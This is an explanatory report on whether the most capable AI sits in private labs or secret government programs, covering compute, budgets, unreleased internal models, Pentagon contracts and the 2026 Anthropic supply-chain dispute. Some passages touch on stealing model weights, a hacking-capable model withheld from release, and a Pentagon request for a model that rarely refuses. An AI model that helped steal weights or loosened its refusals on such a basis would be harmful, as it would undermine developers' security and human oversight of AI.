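# Is the most capable AI in commercial labs or in classified government programs?

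## What does it mean for the frontier to lie in a company or in a secret state program?

Private companies train the most capable AI models that the public knows about. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in late 2026, and armed forces and intelligence agencies buy from companies like these. Most people who work on AI believe that the companies are ahead of governments and that governments are trying to get what the companies make. Outside the field, many people assume that some government, most likely the American one, secretly has better AI than anything on sale.

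The suspicion that the government has the best AI has some basis in history. In the 1960s the US military got advanced electronics before anyone else. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, has long kept some of its best tools highly classified, as VandeHei notes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). But the claim could mean that a state laboratory has trained a better model than any company has, that a spy agency runs a company's newest model before the public gets it, or that officials can stop a company from releasing one. Evidence for any one of these only weakly supports the others.

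### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not anyone outside its developer can use it. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions and summarize intercepted messages, unlike a program that only picks out tanks in photographs. A frontier developer is an organization that can train a frontier model. Frontier developers that are companies are usually called labs.

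A law cannot easily define frontier AI as the most capable at a given time, because that standard keeps changing. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a transparency statute for AI developers, instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later retraining. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that computing for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, a model at the frontier today will have used about one twenty-fifth as much computing as a new frontier model built two years from now. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated, the statute requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027.

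The federal government instead created the category of "covered frontier model", based on how good a model is at hacking and related cyber work, in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test. The order set no threshold, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and gave officials until August to settle one. A model could therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense without being "covered", and outsiders cannot check the threshold because the test is secret.

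### What it takes to make one

Developers first collect and filter an enormous amount of text, computer code and images. They then run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Afterward, they train the model further by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones. This stage needs less computing but a lot of skilled labor.

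Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the training without paying for it. People who don't have the weights depend on someone who does.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Analysts often measure it in units of one popular chip, the Nvidia H100. The largest known AI data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year.

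A developer needs more than the computing for any one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and that it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Roughly half of the 2025 total went to serving customers. A secret program with no customers could do without that half, but it would find it harder to do without the rest, because in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rival that budgeted only for the final run would be assuming it already knew what OpenAI had learned from those experiments. A secret program would also need researchers who can tell which experiments are worth running.

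The company that trains a model and the company that owns the chips can be different. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Colossus 1, the largest data center in early 2025, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Similarly, a government might own many AI chips without using them to train a frontier model, or it might train a model on someone else's machines.

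### Four meanings of "where the frontier lies"

"Where the frontier lies" can refer to who trains the best models, who holds their weights, who may use them first, or who decides whether they are released. For most software one company fills all these roles, but for frontier AI in 2026 they are often split between organizations.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it had trained and whose hacking abilities it judged too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 40 organizations and named 12 of them. The NSA was among the unnamed ones, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the NSA's parent department, the Department of Defense, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The frontier therefore lay in a company if that means who trained the model, but if it means who could use the model, it included a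 spy agency and excluded the public.

A government agency can also use a model without having a copy of it. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes several things that "access" could mean. The agency might send its questions to a service that the company controls, run a copy inside a government facility, or receive the model only to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA uses. The difference matters most in a dispute between the company and the government, because the company can switch off its own service much more easily than it can retrieve a copy of the weights from a government building.

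A government can also interrupt access. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that the directive came ten days after the executive order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it shut out some of the people who had invented Mythos. Parts of the NSA, the government's code-breaking agency, also lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The administration later lifted the restrictions, but it had shown that it could decide who used a model the state had not trained.

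A developer's own staff nearly always get to use a new model first. An internal model is one that a developer has trained and uses but has not released. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that the world's best AI capabilities are now in undisclosed internal models that only company employees can use, and that this leaves a gap in the government's testing and access. Fortune (2026) notes that critics have called internal use a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. Outsiders are therefore right to suspect that somebody has better AI than the public can buy, but a hidden model may be a trade secret rather than a state secret.

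### Four arrangements

Combining the four questions gives a large number of possible worlds, most of them unlikely. Four are worth keeping apart.

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who holds the weights | Who uses the model first | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs with ordinary customers | Company | Company | Company staff, then customers, with agencies among them | Company |
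| Private labs with classified deployment | Company | Company, with a copy on secret government networks | Company staff; agencies before or after the public | Company |
| Private labs under secret state control | Company | Company, perhaps the state too | Company staff and chosen agencies | Company in public, officials in practice |
| State-owned or state-run project | State or its contractors | State | State | State |

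If the company with the most capable AI sells to ordinary customers, a government buys that AI much as a bank does. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026. Federal agencies got them a month later, in August, through a version of OpenAI's business service that had passed the government's security review for cloud software.

A classified program is government work whose content, budget or existence is secret by law. Classification restricts who may know about the work and does not indicate how advanced it is. Classified deployment means running a model, usually a commercial one, on secret government networks. These networks have their own data centers and never connect to the public internet, so the model has to run on machines inside them. Anthropic's Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks until the company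 fell out with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). Secrecy can leave an agency with older technology. In May 2026 the CIA and NSA could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because the networks lacked a recent Nvidia chip that those versions needed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026).

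Under secret state control, companies keep training and selling models, but officials decide which models can be released and which research must stop. On paper, the United States has no such system. The executive order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and rules out using the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing. But VandeHei describes stricter control in practice, writing that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and asked labs to pause mathematical work that might help to break encryption, though it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei does not name the models or the sources for this.

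Some of the surrounding secrecy is easier to document. Critics complained in August that only the companies knew the rules of the new framework. In June, a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the government's own AI testing center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. This is decent evidence that the state reviews models in secret, but it falls well short of showing that officials decide most releases. Such an arrangement would be hard to see from outside, because even California's transparency law lets developers redact whatever national security requires, provided they explain the redaction as far as secrecy allows.

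In a state-owned or state-run project, the government does the work itself or owns whoever does. It could nationalize a company or its AI work, meaning take ownership of it. Or it could set up a Manhattan-style project, named after the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War, which would be a single, secret, state-directed effort that gathers a country's chips and researchers in one place. People who imagine a secret government AI usually have a state project in mind, and it is the only arrangement in which the state is the answer to all four questions. But a state project could also be public, and a secret one could be well behind the companies.

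A country can have several arrangements at once. The United States in 2026 has both ordinary customers and classified deployment, sometimes with the same company, and the reports about the NSA suggest that it also has at least some secret control.

### Declarations and what they leave out

Agreements to limit a dangerous technology often rely on declarations, which are states' formal reports of the activities or facilities that an agreement covers. For AI, a declaration might list large data centers, the chips in them and the biggest training runs. Inspectors compare the report with what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, checks that nuclear plants match the designs that states have submitted, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar checks on data centers to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared machines. A declaration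 gap is AI work that an agreement would cover but that a state leaves out of its report, usually because the work is secret. How much such a gap could hide depends on where the frontier lies. If companies train the best models in commercial data centers, a state can declare most of the work that matters without exposing a military program. If the best models come from a classified program, the undeclared work may be the most important, and it is also harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that inspecting data centers and tracking compute may be much more difficult when the data centers are part of military installations, because visitors could learn other secrets there. Classified deployment falls in between, since a state might declare the data center where a company trained a model but omit the copy running on a secret network.

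## Who trains the most capable models today?

Companies trained all of the models at the top of the public rankings. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from many developers, gave its highest score, 53, to both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two more Anthropic models followed with 51 and 50, then Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 48 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 47. The score combines tests of office work, programming, general knowledge and science. Tests with private questions or answers make up 45 percent of the score, which makes it harder for developers to raise their scores by training on the answers.

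Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index has much the same names near the top. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0. Chinese companies are somewhat behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May, about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro six months earlier. Each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, so six months is only a rough estimate of the gap.

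A few models with public money behind them rank far down these lists. Falcon-H1R-7B, from the Abu Dhabi government-backed Technology Innovation Institute, scored 16 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to the news site AIgazine. That score comes from a different edition of the index, so 16 and 53 are not quite comparable, and Falcon is a small model that competes with others of its size. Epoch AI credits GLM-4.6, a 2025 model with 141 points, to both Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company Z.ai. No defense ministry or spy agency has a model among the leaders.

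The rankings are weaker evidence than they look, because testers can only score models they are allowed to use. If an agency had a better model running on a classified network, the rankings would look the same. Looking at who has the chips, money and people that a frontier model requires is more useful, because those are harder to hide than the model's files.

### Who owns the chips

At the start of 2019, the most powerful known AI supercomputer belonged to the US government. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Scientists used it for many kinds of research. Companies then found that people would pay to use large models, and they began buying far more chips than any science budget paid for.

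*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tracks the ownership of about 500 machines with AI chips from 2019 to early 2025. The dataset draws on company announcements, lists of supercomputers and records of well-known models, and includes only machines with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. Companies held less than 40 percent of the total performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of eight over six years.

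In March 2025, the largest known AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by xAI (now SpaceXAI). It had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. The largest public-sector machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

Pilz and colleagues think they found only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They also suspect they missed more company machines than government ones, because governments publish more about their projects. That assumption is reasonable for government science laboratories but not for intelligence agencies, whose data centers would not turn up in a Google search.

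Chip sales are useful evidence because an agency that hides a building still has to get its chips from a supplier. Epoch AI uses company earnings and analysts' reports to estimate how many AI chips the main manufacturers have delivered, then works out who bought them. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Smaller cloud companies, Chinese buyers and the US national laboratories are among the owners of the rest. Nvidia also reports "sovereign AI" sales, which governments outside the United States support or arrange. These made up about 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of those chips too.

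The remaining 29 percent is still a lot of chips. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading labs were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, including 1.7 million at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind and 1.2 million at Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. If so, the world total was above 12 million, and 29 percent of it was at least 3.5 million, twice what OpenAI was using. Known companies own much of that remainder, but ownership data alone cannot rule out a large secret buyer. The data also would not show an agency renting machines from Amazon or Microsoft, because Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's.

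Government machines with published specifications are easier to compare, and the largest belong to the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The department plans to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It would be the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories, according to *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. A smaller machine, Equinox, will have 10,000. The company figures below come from Epoch AI.

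| Site | Owner or sponsor | Computing power, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, for OpenAI | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, for Anthropic | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Solstice (planned) | Energy Department, with Nvidia and Oracle | roughly 200,000 to 250,000 |
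| El Capitan | Energy Department | roughly 44,000 |

The two government figures are conversions. The Solstice figure assumes that a Blackwell chip does 2 to 2.5 times the work of an H100, and the El Capitan figure is 22 percent of Colossus's 200,000 chips. The company figures are also estimates, based on satellite photographs, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) states that its estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Errors of that size could change the order of the companies, but El Capitan, at about 3 percent of Colossus 2, would still be far from the top.

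Solstice would be about as big as the largest company site was in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow about elevenfold during a public project that took two years to plan and build.

Government machines still lead the TOP500, the best-known list of the world's fastest computers. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops, or about two billion billion calculations a second. El Capitan came second with 1.809, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the top ten were the same in November. But owners enter the list voluntarily, and it ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI training mostly does not. Experts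 told Reuters, whose story ran in The Express Tribune (2026), that the result did not make LineShine the fastest computer for AI. It came fourth on a test closer to AI work.

One finding by Pilz and colleagues supports the case for a government model. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. El Capitan, with 22 percent of Colossus's performance, was therefore big enough on paper in early 2025 to train a model as large as any then known. The government would have had to divert the machine from its main use, maintaining the nuclear stockpile, and find compute for the experiments that come before a final run. The hardware therefore did not rule out a government frontier model in 2025, but training one would have been very inconvenient. Training one on a machine of El Capitan's size is much less plausible in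 late 2026.

### Money and people

Epoch AI estimates that companies' spending on AI data centers and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, has cost $39.3 billion so far, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that this will reach $72.9 billion in early 2028.

The published sums for American security agencies are much smaller. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. That would pay for less than a quarter of New Carlisle. OpenAI has committed more than five times as much to compute in 2026 alone, about triple its 2025 compute budget.

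Open science programs are smaller still. The Genesis Mission, the government's best-known program for applying AI to scientific research, offered $293 million in March 2026 for projects on 21 scientific challenges and drew more than 5,000 submissions. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from consortium members among the first year's achievements, so the program depends partly on its partners. The program also brought its first new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year, so the department can build quickly.

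A large government could easily afford a single frontier training run, which cost close to $1 billion in August 2025, even though costs have risen a good deal since then. The years of experiments are the expensive part. Published budgets show that the US government has not openly paid for a rival to the leading labs, but they leave out whatever the government classifies. A secret rival that worked the way OpenAI does would need a secret budget in the tens of billions of dollars.

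A classified government program would also need people who have trained large models before. According to Pilz and colleagues, the vast majority of known large training runs were on company computers, so most of the engineers who have managed a run across tens of thousands of chips learned to do it at a company. Some of what they know is in published papers, but a lot of it is knowing what went wrong in earlier runs. Staff also account for a substantial and growing share of the cost of developing a model. Government laboratories can't offer researchers stock, as companies can.

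Secrecy makes recruitment even harder. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Acharya and Delaney explain that companies are reluctant to adopt the strictest security, with networks cut off from the internet, because it could slow development and put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture. A classified program would have to adopt such measures from the first day.

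### The models that companies keep to themselves

Acharya and Delaney focused on a different kind of secrecy, within AI companies. Staff test and refine the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for months before the public can use them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months.

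Testing explains some of the delay, and Acharya and Delaney expected competition to explain more of it over time. A model that can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers helps its owner build the next model, so a company that sells access to it also helps its rivals catch up. In 2025, Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that only its employees could use. On this reasoning, the gap between internal and public models should widen as models get better at research, and some of the best may never be released.

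Labs also have reasons not to withhold models. They need revenue from releases to pay for their chips, and they overtake each other quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. A lab that withheld a model for a year would probably see a competitor release something as good, and would have given up the sales for nothing. This limits how far one company can secretly get ahead of public models, as long as its competitors keep releasing theirs.

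Danger could give all the labs a reason to hold back models at the same time. Any other lab whose model could hack as well as Mythos Preview would have had the same reason as Anthropic to withhold it. On June 9, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to customers. It has become harder to tell how much of such a delay is the company's choice. The government's June restrictions on Fable and Mythos lasted nearly three weeks, and OpenAI held back its Sol model for a time after consulting officials. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* puts the word "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing OpenAI's delay.

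Another example is Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician," which the company disclosed in May 2026 and which Epoch AI lists as unreleased.

If Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, two months is a reasonable minimum for the gap in the Mythos case, because Anthropic's staff must have had Mythos for some time before announcing it. Acharya and Delaney's "months" is consistent with that. Two to six months seems a fair guess for the typical gap, but nobody outside the labs has the dates needed to check it.

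OpenAI's main models rose from 150.0 points on Epoch AI's index with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, a three-month wait for release would leave the public about three points behind the lab's own staff, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. That is a real advantage for someone who writes software or looks for security flaws all day, but it is much smaller than the gap people usually imagine when they think somebody secretly has far better AI. The estimate would be too low if the lab's internal model was a sudden jump in capability or was never meant to be sold.

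The unreleased frontier models that outsiders know about are therefore inside companies. Government agencies do get access to such models, as the NSA did with Mythos, but companies train them. The evidence for these models is fairly good, because companies often announce them or release them later, and access sometimes leaks. In July 2025, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A classified model would never be released publicly, so the lack of similar evidence for government models is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

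A state could also reach the frontier by stealing a model. Acharya and Delaney pointed out that matching the leading lab would require stealing an internal model, because by the time a model is public, its developer is usually months ahead. They could not say how well each lab was protected. The only company rating they cited was Google's for Gemini 2.5, which Google aligned with level 2 on a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. Level 5 means security against the world's most capable attackers.

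## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies buy, and what do they build themselves?

A government on good terms with a lab doesn't have to steal its model. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the firms would build "agentic" tools, in which a model works through a job with many steps instead of just answering a question. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and so do the court papers quoted below.)

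These contracts are small by the AI industry's standards. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, and OpenAI has committed about 500 times that to compute in 2026. Such a contract is too small to pay for training a frontier model. The Pentagon was paying for work on models that the companies had already trained.

### What is in the contracts

The Pentagon announced the deals without specifying which missions they would support. The Intercept, a news site, sued for related documents under the Freedom of Information Act and got more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes prototypes for fighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. These prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

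Under the agreements, the companies give the department access to their best language models and brief officials on what is likely to come next. The department can give the companies test data drawn from military work and brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. All four companies also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that this lets companies judge the risks of their own products.

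It would be odd for the Pentagon's main AI office to buy forecasts from the labs if it already had access to better AI in a classified program. The purchase suggests that the office learns about the frontier from the companies. It proves little about the NSA or the CIA, because the office may not know about every secret program.

Some contracts also combine buying with building. Under an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI engineers can work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. The government blacked out its descriptions of some later deliverables, which could include a model that only the military has. Unless the later deals are far larger than the original ones, any such model would have to be an adapted version of an existing one.

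One disputed clause suggests what the Pentagon wants from a special version. The government released a document asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely turns down a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the wording came from a draft and that the company rejected it. Either way, the department was asking for fewer refusals rather than greater capability.

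### Portals and secret networks

Many military staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) calls it the department's own internal platform, and officials counted more than a million users within months. But the Pentagon didn't train any of the portal's main models. Google's Gemini came first, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Officials had promised those two "soon" almost nine months earlier. The portal handles only unclassified work, and the military edition of ChatGPT launched with basic features, with more promised.

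Getting a model onto a secret network is harder. Anthropic got Claude onto one through a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies. Agencies usually store classified documents separately from the model. When an analyst types a question, software searches only the documents the analyst has clearance to read and passes the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The system often erases the session afterward. The model's weights never change, so it can't reveal to an analyst working on Iraq what it was given for someone working on China.

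Claude also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. By then the Pentagon had declared Anthropic, Claude's maker, a security risk.

In May the Pentagon signed agreements to put outside companies' products on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW listed seven firms: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle. Several of these firms are on the list more for their chips or data centers than for their models.

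A buyer that has its own copy of a model's weights depends less on the developer. In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of one of its reasoning models to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists from the nuclear-weapons laboratories to use on the Venado supercomputer there. The laboratories still depend on OpenAI for the next model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about that kind of dependence.

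### The break with Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed these customers some uses that it forbade to others, including offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Its "red lines" still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it couldn't see what the military asked Claude.

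In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that no vendor should have a veto over the military. In January 2026 he ordered an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

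An Anthropic executive made things worse by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling at length. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

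On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply the model. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

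OpenAI reportedly finalized its own deal for classified networks the same day. It says the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, which sounds a lot like what Anthropic had asked for. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had accepted "safety theater." Outsiders can't easily judge whether he is right, because the government redacted the whole section on system oversight in OpenAI's amended contract.

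### Two courts, two answers

Congress created the supply-chain-risk label in 2010, when it was worried about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic under two laws, the 2010 provision and a broader one from 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which is how it won one case and lost the other.

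Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the government's actions in March and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the government's whole justification rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The government eventually accepted that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Lin also pointed out that on March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

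On September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic told the court that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The company's motives didn't matter under that law. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and becoming a national security threat.

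The two rulings disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggest. A delivered copy of Claude doesn't change, so Lin was right that Anthropic can't remotely break it once it is on a secret network. But that copy soon falls behind the newest models, and whoever trains its replacement decides how the replacement behaves. So the Pentagon can own a model outright and still depend on the company that made it. This is true of every vendor, and as Lin noted, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

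On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider boycott still stands.

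### What the Pentagon did without Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its offices to remove Anthropic's products passed at the start of September. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would move by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was Anthropic's main opponent in the dispute, so his account is weak evidence of how the products compare.

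All the replacements that officials have named came from other companies. The Pentagon was removing the main model from its secret networks while it was fighting a war. If it had a general-purpose model of its own anywhere near the frontier, this was an obvious time to use it. The absence of one from the named replacements is fairly strong evidence that no such model was available for ordinary classified work. It is weaker evidence against a small, tightly held program at an intelligence agency, whose managers would be unlikely to reveal it just to make the change easier for Maven's users.

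Michael concluded instead that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because its maker might have fallen behind. The Pentagon's remedy is to have several vendors. This protects it if one company refuses, but would not help much if all the leading labs refused the same thing. A government that expected this would have a good reason to build its own model.

The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview although its parent department had banned the company. Lin's ruling cites press reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model, and that the White House budget office was drafting rules to let other agencies use it. Lin didn't hold a trial to test these reports, but no one challenged Anthropic's evidence that it had briefed senior officials on Mythos and given access to government partners. On May 19, the day government lawyers defended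 the blacklisting before the appeals court, officials were still working out how to adopt Mythos to counter cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

With a better hacking model of its own, the NSA would have had less reason to put up with this embarrassment, though it might still have wanted Mythos in order to learn what other people would soon be able to do with it. The agency's head start over other users was short. By early June Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

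### What the June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to do

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, is the fullest public statement of what the national security agencies are meant to buy and build. Its general rule is that agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and that frontier models are to reach national security staff "without delay."

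As an exception, an agency may customize AI or develop it internally where a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations". The exception has no limit on size or cost, so it could cover a secret project to train a large model. It also covers small tools, such as a chatbot for sorting intercepted faxes, and the rest of the memorandum reads like instructions for dealing with suppliers. Officials must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on. They must also try to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Waivers of up to a year are possible for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. These might cover the NSA's use of an Anthropic model, although the memorandum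 names no company.

A government that buys models also has to test them. The cloud providers and the Pentagon tested every new version of Claude before approving it for operations, according to Lin's ruling. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about companies' proprietary systems to check them properly. To address this, the memorandum calls for a government test range and standard evaluation methods.

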